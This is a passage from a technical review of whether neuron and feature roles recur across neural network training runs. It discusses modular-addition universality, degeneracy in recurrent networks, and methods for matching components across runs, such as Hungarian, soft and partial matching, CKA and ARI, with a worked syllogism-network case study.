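The outcome depended most on how unequal the outgoing weights were at the start, and also on the overall scale of the weights. This held for ReLU and for S-shaped activation functions, although earlier work had found that only the S-shaped ones led to specialisation. The paper's abstract says that "high weight entropy" favours specialisation, which is confusing because unequal weights have low entropy by the formula.

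These experiments changed the distribution of the starting weights, whereas a new seed only redraws them from the same distribution. The draw could matter a great deal in a two-unit network, because if the two outgoing weights are independent normal draws, some seeds will start with nearly equal weights and others with one weight close to zero. Some runs may therefore specialise and others not. A wide layer has a similar mix of large and small weights under every seed, so whether it specialises should vary more between recipes than between seeds. The small spread in Abedsoltan and colleagues' networks is consistent with that.

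An explicit penalty in the loss can also override the effect of initialisation. Jarvis and colleagues trained autoencoders with 2,048 features, some with the usual sparsity penalty and some without. Initialising the outgoing weights to be larger than the incoming ones made the unpenalised autoencoders much sparser but had no effect on the penalised ones.

### The same kind of role, a different instance

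Networks can specialise reliably even when what they specialise in varies. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine two elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members. Examples include the numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113, and the 120 ways of reordering five objects, combined by doing one reordering after the other.

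The networks used a method based on representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. Each network converts its inputs $a$ and $b$ to $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ and multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$. It scores each possible answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$. The trace is largest when $c=ab$. For addition modulo $n$, the matrices are rotations by the angle $2\pi fa/n$, where $f$ is a whole number called the frequency, and the score is proportional to $\cos(2\pi f(a+b-c)/n)$.

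In one network trained on the reorderings, 7 of the 128 hidden neurons handled the "sign" representation, which records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another 119 handled the four-dimensional "standard" representation, and 2 never fired. Removing the standard part of the neurons' output raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, and removing the sign part raised it to 0.0009. Both are roles in the full sense, with known inputs and outputs and a measured effect of ablation.

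Networks trained from 50 different seeds varied in which representations they learned. Sign and standard were the most common, three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks show weak universality, in which all of them draw on one family of circuits, but not strong universality, in which they all learn the same circuits.

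How arbitrary the choice is depends on the group. For addition modulo a prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant preserves addition but exchanges the frequencies. This makes frequencies interchangeable in much the same way as components, so the equal-probability argument also applies to them if the network's initialisation does not distinguish between the numbers. With modulus 59, a neuron of frequency 15 responds similarly to numbers four apart, because 4 × 15 = 60, just over one full turn. If every input is first multiplied by 4, the neuron behaves as one of frequency 1. No such relabelling exchanges the representations of the group of reorderings, and there some representations were learned more often than others across seeds.

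Whether a role recurs can therefore depend on how finely the researcher describes it. For example, the role "computes one frequency of the sum" will be present in every run, while the more specific "computes frequency 15" will be present in only some.

Modular addition also supplied a well-known counterexample to universality, which has since weakened. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers could learn two different algorithms for it. Write $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the angles that represent the two inputs. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles and obtains the point $(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b), \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b))$. The "pizza" algorithm adds the two points themselves and obtains

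$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b).$$

The length of this sum depends on the difference between the inputs and is zero when the points are opposite. The researchers associated the clock with ordinary learned attention and the pizza with attention fixed to be uniform.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that clock and pizza networks differ in their individual neurons but both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then compared hundreds of trained networks by grouping all the neurons that share a frequency. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer arranged the inputs in the flat disc that the pizza formula gives, and two dimensions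 accounted for more than 99% of the variation. This was true even of a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, formed a torus instead. This is a two-dimensional surface like that of a ring, and it spanned four dimensions of the neurons' activity. The disc is a flattened projection of that torus, so the researchers count the two as one family. Sager and colleagues add that every tested learning rule that generalised led to the same frequency-based algorithm, and that the effective number of neurons varied with the learning rule but little with the seed.

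These results remove the strongest evidence that networks learn unrelated algorithms for modular addition, but they do not affect Chughtai and colleagues' finding that the specific representations differ between runs.

### What makes recurrent networks converge

The largest controlled study of how much solutions vary used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 of these networks, generally 50 per condition. The four tasks were to remember the latest signal on several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate a sine wave of a given frequency, and track a position from speed and direction. Each network trained until it reached a set error for its task, so that differences in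 skill would not be mistaken for differences in solution.

"Solution degeneracy" is their term for how much networks that perform equally well differ. They measured it in three ways:

- **Behaviour:** the standard deviation across networks of the error on longer sequences, usually twice the training length.
- **Dynamics:** how differently the hidden states evolve. For each network they fitted a matrix $A$ that predicts the next step of its activity from recent steps, and they compared two networks by $\min_C\|A_1-CA_2C^{-1}\|_F$, where $C$ ranges over rotations and reflections and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the root of the summed squared entries.
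- **Weights:** the distance between recurrent weight matrices after the best renumbering of units, $\min_P\|W_1-P^\top W_2P\|_F$.

They then varied four factors. They made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or adding a second objective. They adjusted the strength of feature learning, the degree to which training reshapes the network's internal features instead of relying on its initial random ones. They also changed the number of units and added penalties that favoured sparse or low-rank weights (matrices built from a few simple patterns).

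| Factor increased | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Fall | Rise | Fall |
| Feature learning | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Network size | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalty | Fall | Fall | Fall |

The first row supports the claim that the task shapes the solution. A harder task leaves fewer ways to succeed, so the dynamics become more alike. But the weights move further apart, probably in part because harder tasks drive stronger feature learning, which takes each network further from its random start. Stronger feature learning also made behaviour on longer sequences less consistent, and Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting. They held the strength of feature learning constant when they tested the effect of size. In standard networks, extra width tends to weaken feature learning, which can make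 the dynamics less consistent.

These results do not show that individual units have recurring roles, because the dynamics measure, like comparisons of whole representations, is unaffected by rotations that mix the units. Results for the whole network also depend on the measure, since the four factors had different effects when the researchers compared static representations instead of dynamics.

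Smaller studies show that initialisation can still determine which of several distinct kinds of solution a network learns. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) sorted the solutions to each of its tasks into a few types and, in a two-neuron network, traced the type to the initial connections.

A task may also permit solutions other than the one networks usually learn. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers penalised each new network to the extent that the activity of earlier networks could predict its own. These networks solved standard neuroscience tasks without the stable resting states that ordinary training usually produces, and some did better under difficult conditions outside the training range. The usual solution recurs partly because ordinary training favours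 it, so changing the training method could alter roles that recur across every seed.

Recurrence can also be partial. The networks in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) learned to switch between rhythms of different speeds, including a theta rhythm. In most runs, the population of neurons that produced the theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the rest, but other parts of the internal structure differed from run to run.

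## How components are matched across runs

To judge whether a role recurs, a researcher first has to match the components of one run to those of another. This requires choosing a signature, which is a list of measurements that describes each component's role, and an assignment rule, which pairs components based on how similar their signatures are.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) set out most of the matching methods that researchers still use. They trained four copies of an image network based on AlexNet from different random starts, and the copies' ImageNet accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. The researchers recorded every unit's activation across the validation images and correlated it with the activation of each unit in the same layer of another copy. They then paired the units, first allowing several to share a partner and then requiring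 one-to-one matches. Where single units did not correspond, they looked for small groups that did.

### Signatures

A signature is only useful if its entries mean the same thing in both runs. Entry 12 in a list of activations can be the response to the same photograph in both networks, but entry 12 in a list of incoming weights is the connection from unit 12 of the layer below, and that unit probably has a different role in each run.

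| Signature | What the runs must share | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming and outgoing weights | The numbering of the layers on either side | That two units do the same thing at different scales |
| Activations on shared inputs | The inputs | Roles that those inputs do not engage |
| Attention patterns | The tokens in the prompts | What the head passes on |
| Routing frequencies | The categories of token | Different choices within a category, and what the expert does with the tokens |
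| Ablation effects | The inputs and the measure of error | Roles that another component can take over |

Guan could use weights as a unit's signature because the networks had a single hidden layer between fixed inputs and fixed classes. Each signature combined the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which came to 2,822 numbers for the Reddit posts and 773 for the Yelp reviews. In a deeper network, the units in neighbouring layers are also numbered arbitrarily. Ainsworth and colleagues' weight-matching algorithm handles this by renumbering one layer at a time, with the others fixed, until the numbering stops changing.

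Weight signatures can also differ between units that have the same role. With ReLU, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, a unit with incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 4 becomes one with incoming weights (2, 4) and outgoing weight 2, and the two signatures are a distance of 3 apart. Guan notes that the alignment did not remove this symmetry, which may have inflated the measured distances.

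Correlating activations avoids the problem because correlation ignores scale. But correlation captures only linear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear ones. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. Neither measure can separate the fur and dog-body detectors mentioned earlier if the test photographs never show fur without a dog.

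For attention heads, Bali and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between two heads' full tables of attention weights and averaged it over prompts. The absolute scores need careful interpretation because the first token can attend only to itself, so every head shares that entry. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the current token therefore have a similarity of 0.2 on a five-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that similarity between runs fell sharply as prompts lengthened from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute the fall to more varied interactions between tokens, but the shared entry would also contribute because it has less effect on the score in longer prompts.

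An expert's routing signature could list the share of nouns, digits or punctuation marks that the router sends to it. Such a list is easy to compare between runs, but it is crude for experts with no single subject, like those in the language models described earlier.

How SAE features should be matched depends on whether researchers retrained the SAE or the model itself. If two SAEs describe the same model, their decoder columns are directions in the same space, so they can be compared directly. If the models come from different runs, the same direction may mean something different in each. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, faced a similar problem when comparing features from different layers of one model. They described each feature by the tokens on which it was most active, weighted by its activation.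 They looked up each token's activation vector in a single reference layer and measured how far one feature's weighted set of vectors would have to move to become the other's. Two features can be close on this measure without being active on exactly the same tokens. The method should also work between runs if one run supplies the reference vectors for both.

### Assignment rules

Suppose that runs A and B have three components each, with these similarities between signatures:

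| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The best-match method pairs each component of run A with the most similar component of run B. For example, A1 and A2 both match B1, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.85, and A3 matches B3 with a similarity of 0.70. The total similarity is 2.45, and B2 has no partner. Starting from run B gives different pairs. B1 and B2 both match A1, B3 matches A3, and the total is 2.40.

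Greedy one-to-one matching pairs the two components with the highest similarity in the table, sets them aside and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1 (0.90) and A3 with B3 (0.70), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.30). The total similarity is 1.90.

Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity,

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

The best pairing matches A1 with B2 (0.80), A2 with B1 (0.85) and A3 with B3 (0.70), for a total of 2.35. A1 loses 0.10 compared with the greedy pairing, but A2 gains 0.55. Three components allow only six pairings, so checking them all is easy. For larger layers, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without checking every one, and its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of components.

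The Hungarian pairs may be wrong despite their higher total. Hungarian matching separates A1 and B1, although they are each other's closest counterparts. That makes sense if every role in run A also exists in run B, because B1 is then the only plausible partner for A2. If run B lacks A2's role, the greedy pairing is more accurate, and the researcher should discard the pair A2–B2.

Bali and colleagues use best-match within a layer and argue that this makes Hungarian matching unnecessary. They are right that the result does not depend on the numbering, and best-match is enough to show whether each head has a close counterpart. But it cannot show that the whole set of roles recurred, because several heads may share one counterpart. In the table above, the average best-match similarity is 0.82 even though B2 has no partner. Scores rose slightly when Bali and colleagues let heads match across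 all layers, as they would with any larger pool of candidates. This is one reason a match score needs a chance baseline, the score the same procedure gives when there is no shared role.

A one-to-one rule cannot pair every component when the two layers differ in size. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, allow a component to divide its match among several partners. In their analogy, the $N_A$ components of run A are warehouses that each hold $1/N_A$ of some material, and the $N_B$ components of run B each need $1/N_B$ of it. If $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from component $i$ to component $j$, the score is

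$$\max_{P\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}S_{ij},\qquad \sum_jP_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_A},\qquad \sum_iP_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_B}.$$

When both runs have the same number of components, splitting a component's weight among several partners never improves the best total similarity, so soft matching gives the same pairs as the Hungarian algorithm. The score is the average similarity of those pairs, here 2.35/3 = 0.78.

Soft matching gives the same score in both directions and does not automatically favour wide layers. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with two three-unit networks, X and Y, that have nothing in common, and a six-unit network, Z, that contains counterparts of all their units. Best-match gives a perfect score when X or Y is compared with Z, which might suggest that X and Y are alike. Soft matching gives 0.5 in both cases because each smaller network has counterparts for only half of Z's units.

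### A renumbered copy, a split role and an unused component

Suppose that run B is a renumbered copy of run A, so that every component has a perfect counterpart. Comparing components by index misses most of these counterparts. With activation signatures, all four rules find every counterpart, provided that no two components in the network are identical. If two are identical, best-match may give both the same partner.

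Weight signatures can fail this test if the layer below is also renumbered in the copy. A unit with incoming weights (2, 0, 1) might have (0, 1, 2) in the copy. The cosine similarity between these lists is only 0.4, although they belong to the same unit.

Now suppose the runs divide one role differently. A1 responds to all brackets, while B1 responds only to round brackets and B2 only to square ones. A2 and B3 both track whether the subject is plural. If the two bracket signals are uncorrelated and equally strong, A1 has a correlation of $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, with each of B1 and B2. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, derive the general rule that correlations shrink by a factor of $1/\sqrt n$ when units in one network each carry a single feature and units in the other mix $n$ features equally. For three features,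 this gives 0.58.

Greedy and Hungarian matching both fail when A1 in run A corresponds to both B1 and B2 in run B. They pair A1 with one of the two and leave the other unmatched, or pair it with an unrelated component if run A has one left over. Li and colleagues suspected this was happening in their networks. If one network uses six filters for faces and the other uses five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated filter. Where one-to-one matching and best-match disagreed, the one-to-one pairs were often much worse. Best-match can reveal the split, but only when matching from run B to run A, because B1 and B2 are then both matched to A1.

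Soft matching also has trouble with the split because it gives every component in a run the same weight. A1 has half of the total weight in its run, but B1 and B2 together have two thirds of the weight in theirs. The remaining sixth has to be matched to A2, which has nothing to do with brackets, so the score is 0.69. If the runs had equal numbers of components, soft matching would reduce to Hungarian matching and would not divide A1.

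To handle split roles, Li and colleagues predicted each unit's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the bracket example, this would recover A1 exactly as B1 plus B2. It could not recover B1 from run A, because A1 does not distinguish the two kinds of bracket. Running the prediction in both directions shows which network makes the finer distinction.

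In the real networks, many units had no good single match. The share of units with no correlation above 0.5 with any unit in the other network was 17%, 37%, 63%, 92% and 75% in layers one to five. In the first two layers, a few units in the other network were often enough to predict a unit well, on average 4.7 in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the three later layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty. The roles in those layers may have differed between networks, or the method may have failed to find the correspondence.

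Many-to-many matching compares groups on both sides. Li and colleagues built groups by repeatedly joining the units, and then the clusters of units, that best predicted one another. In some groups, four units from each network spanned roughly the same four-dimensional space of activations. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) gives a stricter definition, in which two groups match exactly if every neuron in either group is a weighted sum of neurons in the other. If no neuron in a network is a weighted sum of the network's other neurons, the overlap of two exact matches is also an exact match. Each neuron that belongs to a match therefore has a unique smallest match, and the number of matches that cannot be broken down further is at most proportional to the number of neurons. A1 does not match the group of B1 and B2 under this definition, because A1 alone cannot reproduce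 either of them.

Another option is to match features instead of neurons. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks from different seeds on the same 64 artificial features. The networks mixed their shared features so differently that almost no neuron had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.5 or more. Comparing SAE features instead raised soft-matching scores sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered them for networks with eight, perhaps because the two smaller networks had learned few features in common. SAE features also vary with the SAE's own seed, which complicates their use in a study of seeds.

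An unused component can also be matched when it should not be. Suppose both runs share two roles, A3 does nothing, and B3 has a role that run A lacks. A good rule would leave A3 and B3 unmatched, but greedy, Hungarian and soft matching all pair them. This lowers the average similarity from 1 to about 0.67, although the shared roles recurred perfectly. Best-match also gives A3 a partner, the best of three poor candidates. If A3's output never changes, its correlations are undefined because the formula divides by its standard deviation, which is zero. Comparing attention patterns may produce a spurious match, since two idle heads that both attend to the first token look almost identical without sharing a role.

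In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) match only a fraction $s$ of the total weight assigned to the components, so some components can stay partly or wholly unmatched. To choose $s$, they calculate the matching cost for many values of $s$ and look for the elbow, the point where the cost curve bends most sharply.

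A test of partial matching used artificial data in which 100 neurons of a reference network had true counterparts. Candidate 1 contained all 100 counterparts and 60 neurons of pure noise. Candidate 2 had 100 neurons, but only 80 were counterparts. Ordinary soft matching scored candidate 2 higher, 0.415 to 0.339, because it had to match much of the reference network to candidate 1's noise neurons. Partial matching correctly scored candidate 1 higher, 0.715 to 0.645.

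The elbow gives only an approximate fraction. In another simulation, with 100 true pairs among 120 neurons on one side and 190 on the other, the correct fraction was 100/190, or 0.53. The rule gave 0.47, which excluded the noise but also about ten genuine matches. The rule would also fail on the renumbered copy, where the matching cost is zero at every fraction and there is no elbow. Because it never gives $s=1$, it would leave some perfect pairs unmatched. Keeping every pair above a similarity threshold avoids this, but then the researcher has to justify the threshold.

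Matching every unit and then dropping the pairs with the lowest correlations performed poorly when Kapoor and colleagues tried it on two ResNet-18 image networks that they had trained from different random starts. The forced pairs affect all the others, so a low correlation does not reliably identify a unit without a counterpart. Partial matching gave nearly the same results as an exhaustive search that removed units one at a time and repeated the whole matching after each removal.

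### Aligning many runs at once

With more than two runs, matching each pair of runs separately may give contradictory results. Unit 4 of run A may match unit 9 of run B, which matches unit 2 of run C, while a direct comparison of A and C matches unit 4 with a different unit. Guan avoided this by matching every run to a shared centroid, an artificial set of units that averages all the runs.

For each period of data, the procedure averages the signatures of the ten networks to form a centroid, uses Hungarian matching to renumber each network to fit it, recomputes the average and repeats until nothing changes. If $g_k^{(s)}$ is the signature of unit $k$ in the network from seed $s$, and $\bar g_j$ is position $j$ of the centroid, each matching step finds

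$$\pi^{(s)}=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_k\big\|g_k^{(s)}-\bar g_{\pi(k)}\big\|^2.$$

Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the networks and the centroid, so the procedure eventually settles. But it may settle on a poor alignment, because the first average mixes units with unrelated roles. Repeating the procedure from several initial centroids would show how much the result depends on the starting centroid.

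Guan aligned 350 networks for Reddit and 560 for Yelp in this way. In plots of the main directions of variation in their weights, the networks clustered by seed before alignment and mainly by period afterwards. They probably clustered by seed at first because reusing a seed gives the same starting weights in every period, so similar roles tend to develop at the same indices. Alignment revealed the effect of the data but did not make the networks nearly identical. Three directions captured only about 11% of the variation in the aligned weights.

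Matching runs to a centroid guarantees consistent matches, so their consistency is not evidence that the roles recurred. Every run also has to fill every position. If only six of ten runs have a role, the other four fill its position with whatever units they have left, and the centroid there becomes a mixture that may not resemble any real unit.

### Comparisons that need no matching

Some questions do not require pairs of components. If a network uses one state at a time, two runs can be compared by whether they group the same moments together. The Rand index is the proportion of pairs of moments on which the runs agree, either by putting both moments in one state or by putting them in different states. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects this for chance:

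$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\mathrm{RI}-\mathbb E[\mathrm{RI}]}{\max(\mathrm{RI})-\mathbb E[\mathrm{RI}]}.$$

An adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1 means two runs group the moments identically, and 0 is the average for random labels. If one run labels six moments 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and another labels them 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, no moment has the same label in both runs, but the ARI is 1 because the groups are the same. If the second run instead gives 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, the runs agree on whether two moments belong together for 10 of the 15 pairs. The unadjusted Rand index is then 0.67, compared with 0.51 expected by chance, and the ARI is 0.32.

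Basilone, Bergamin and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Analysis of Sus Scrofa Movement Using Hidden Markov Models and Networks*, used the ARI to compare hidden Markov models of wild boar movement fitted with different seeds. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as switches between a few unobserved states, such as resting or travelling. They fitted a five-state model to each boar's GPS track 20 times. The median ARI between fits was above 0.75 for most animals, with slightly more variation among juveniles.

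Basilone and colleagues conclude that the model consistently finds the same sequence of states. The scores show strong agreement, but a median of 0.75 still allows substantial differences. The ARI also doesn't show which states differ. Four states might recur exactly while the fifth changes every time, or all five might shift a little. Applying the ARI to gated states would mean labelling each input with the state that has the largest gate weight, which discards the proportions of the mixture. In either case, the ARI compares only when states are active, not what they do.

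Whole-layer measures compare how two layers arrange the same inputs. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. For each pair of inputs, take the dot product of the layer's two activation vectors after subtracting each unit's average. This gives a table $K$ for one network and $L$ for the other. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the tables,

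$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change if a network's activations are all rotated or rescaled together. A network and a copy with its units renumbered therefore have a CKA of 1, but CKA cannot identify the roles of individual units. If one network has a unit for brackets $b$ and a unit for plurals $p$, and another has units that output $(b+p)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-p)/\sqrt2$, their CKA is also 1. Yet removing one unit would erase a single signal in the first network and damage both signals in the second.

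Khosla and Williams used this difference to test whether individual units matter. They gradually rotated the activations of one image network and compared them with those of another network trained from a different seed. Such a rotation doesn't change CKA, but the soft-matching score fell steadily in both early and late layers. The networks' units were therefore more alike than random directions in the same spaces.

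A low CKA score is also ambiguous, because two networks can represent the same features and still score low. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, studied networks that represent more features than they have neurons. If two networks encode the same $n$ features in $m$ neurons each, using independent random mixtures, their expected CKA is roughly $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, it is only about 0.09. In simulations, two networks that shared every feature could score lower than two less compressed networks that shared only some.

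Real networks may mix features in more similar ways, which would make the effect smaller. Liu and colleagues also trained networks to compress the features in a recoverable form. The raw activations still became less similar with compression, but the features recovered from one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that common whole-layer measures often disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random start have learned similar representations.

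## Roles that recur by definition and roles that recur as a finding

Matching compares the components of two runs without naming what they do. Many studies use a shorter method, in which the researcher names a role in one run and then looks for a component that fits it in each of the others. The result depends heavily on how the researcher defines the role, because some definitions guarantee that every run has a component that fits. Anthony's five-state network is useful for checking this because it is small enough for the results from all five seeds to fit in one table.

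### The five-state network

Anthony trained the network on syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion about two terms, a and c, from two premises linking each of them to a third. An example is "All artists are bakers; some bakers are not climbers." Each premise has one of four forms, which logicians abbreviate as A (all), E (no), I (some) and O (some are not). The terms can be arranged in four ways, so there are 64 possible pairs of premises. A person can answer with one of eight conclusions, such as "Oac" (some a are not c), or say that nothing follows. The network had to predict how often people gave each of these nine answers, using data from a 2012 meta-analysis by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird.

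The network reads each syllogism as a list of 29 numbers and passes it to two separate pathways. The "intuition" pathway has four hidden units and 165 parameters, including biases. The "deliberation" pathway, which contains the five gated states and their gate, has 470 parameters. On syllogisms outside the training data, the deliberation pathway's predictions correlated with the human answers at 0.8152, compared with 0.7272 for the intuition pathway.

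Anthony examined the states closely in a main run with 51 syllogisms for training and 13 for testing. A state "wins the gate" on a syllogism if it has the largest share of the mixture. The test correlation with all five states was 0.8475.

| State | Gate wins in training (of 51) | Gate wins in testing (of 13) | Described role | Test correlation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 | Specialist in the answer Oac | 0.7331 |
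| 2 | 6 | 1 | Valid syllogisms with AA or AE premises | 0.7384 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Effectively unused | 0.8474 |
| 4 | 22 | 11 | General-purpose workhorse | 0.2642 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Syllogisms with E premises | 0.5519 |

State 1 is the clearest specialist. On its own, it put about 99% of its average prediction on Oac, and removing it raised the error on that answer from 0.090 to 0.175. State 4 ranked first in the gate most often, and removing it hurt performance the most.

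Anthony then trained the network five more times. The dominant state in each run is the one that wins the gate most often in testing, and a dead state is one that wins it on none of the 64 syllogisms.

| Seed | Intuition, test correlation | Deliberation, test correlation | Gain | Dominant state | Dead states | Oac-leaning state | Largest ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7051 | 0.8739 | 0.1688 | 2 | 3, 5 | 3 | 2 |
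| 2 | 0.7291 | 0.8072 | 0.0781 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7606 | 0.8141 | 0.0535 | 1 | 2, 4, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.6983 | 0.8061 | 0.1077 | 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8261 | 0.8372 | 0.0111 | 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 4 |

In this table, every run has a dominant state, a comparatively Oac-leaning state and several states with little or no use, but the state numbers that fill these roles change between runs. Anthony concludes from this that the network develops "stable role structure".

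Anthony treats the main run as an illustration and says that the analyses do not give a clean symbolic account of what each state does. Anthony also notes that a dead state can still contribute to the mixture, because "dead" refers only to gate wins. The paper's other caveats are that the human data are averages over many people, that syllogisms are a narrow domain, and that Anthony did not test whether the results depend on giving the two pathways' errors equal weight in training.

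### Titles that some state has to hold

Two of the recurring roles would appear in the table whatever the network had learned, even if it had not been trained. One of the five states always wins the gate most often, barring a tie, and with 13 test syllogisms it must win at least three. One state also always leans towards Oac more than the others do, even if none leans far.

In the main run, the Oac specialist wins the gate on some syllogisms and a different state is the workhorse. This arrangement was not guaranteed to recur, and according to the published table, it appears in none of the five later runs. In seeds 2, 4 and 5, the dominant state is also the Oac-leaning one. In seeds 1 and 3 they are different states, but the Oac-leaning one is dead. The table names only one Oac-leaning state per run, so seeds 1 and 3 may also contain a second one that is active.

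Five runs are too few to settle much here. If the published gate wins were kept but the Oac title in each run went to one of the five states at random, the main run's arrangement would appear in 1.8 of the five runs on average, and in none of them about 9% of the time. The dominant state would have the Oac title in one run on average, and in three or more about 6% of the time. The table therefore gives no evidence that a separate Oac specialist recurs, and only weak evidence that the two roles tend to merge.

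In seed 3, state 5 never wins the gate, yet removing it does more damage than removing any other state. This is possible because the gate mixes the states instead of choosing one. Suppose that states 1, 3 and 5 have shares of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 on half the syllogisms, and 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40 on the other half. State 5 always comes second, but its average share is 0.40, while states 1 and 3 each average 0.30. The main run's state 5 also won none of the 13 test syllogisms, but removing it cut the test correlation to 0.5519.

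Gate wins are therefore a poor measure of contribution. If a large ablation effect counts as activity, seed 3 is more like the main run, because its Oac-leaning state is active and separate from the dominant one. But the state with the largest ablation effect in the main run was the workhorse, not the specialist. Ablation is also an imperfect measure, because removing a state with a share of 0.40 increases the others' shares by two thirds, and some of the damage may come from their excess influence.

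Each seed also changed the split between training and test syllogisms, so two test sets of 13 share only 2.6 syllogisms on average. The dominant states in seeds 1 and 2 were therefore dominant on mostly different questions. Abedsoltan and colleagues avoided this in their study of clustered data by keeping the data fixed across three runs and changing only the starting weights and the batches.

Some of Anthony's findings hold up. The dominant state was number 2, 3, 1, 1 and 4 in the five runs, which fits the argument that a state's index is arbitrary. Deliberation outperformed intuition in every run, though only barely in seed 5. The network also used its states unevenly each time, and between one and three of them never won a syllogism. If the gate picked a winner at random for each of the 64 syllogisms, the probability of a given state never winning would be $0.8^{64}$, or less than one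 in a million.

However, random choice is a weak baseline. Similar syllogisms receive similar gate shares even before training, so an untrained gate may also leave some states without a win. The ablations in the main run are better evidence of uneven use, because they lowered the correlation by amounts ranging from almost nothing to 0.58.

### Rank and threshold

Let $s_i$ be the score of component $i$ in a run, for example the share of its output that goes to Oac. A rank-defined role belongs to whichever component has the highest score,

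$$s_i=\max_j s_j,$$

and some component always does. A threshold-defined role belongs to every component with

$$s_i\ge\tau,$$

where the researcher fixes $\tau$ before looking at the new runs. A run may have several such components or none, so it is informative when every run has one.

The role of the specialised neurons in clustered data recurs as a finding, since a neuron counted as specialised only if its weights passed a fixed threshold. Abedsoltan and colleagues also measured how much of each specialised neuron's activity came from its own cluster's inputs. Only 46% of the specialised neurons received more than half of their activity from their own cluster with the GELU activation function, compared with 66% with ReLU. Passing the weight threshold is therefore weak evidence of when a neuron fires.

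The choice of threshold is often arbitrary. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) calls a neuron universal if its correlation with neurons in other runs exceeds a baseline by 0.5, and acknowledges that no principled threshold exists. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), used the same value, which at least ruled out choosing a threshold to suit the new results.

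Reporting results at several thresholds also helps. Li tested whether removing an SAE feature and removing its match from another SAE changed a vision model's output in the same way. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 0.25 times the squared size of the first change, a bound Li set in advance. In one setting, 70% of pairs passed. With a bound of 0.1, 61% would have passed, and with a bound of 0.5, 75%, so the conclusion there does not depend on the exact bound.

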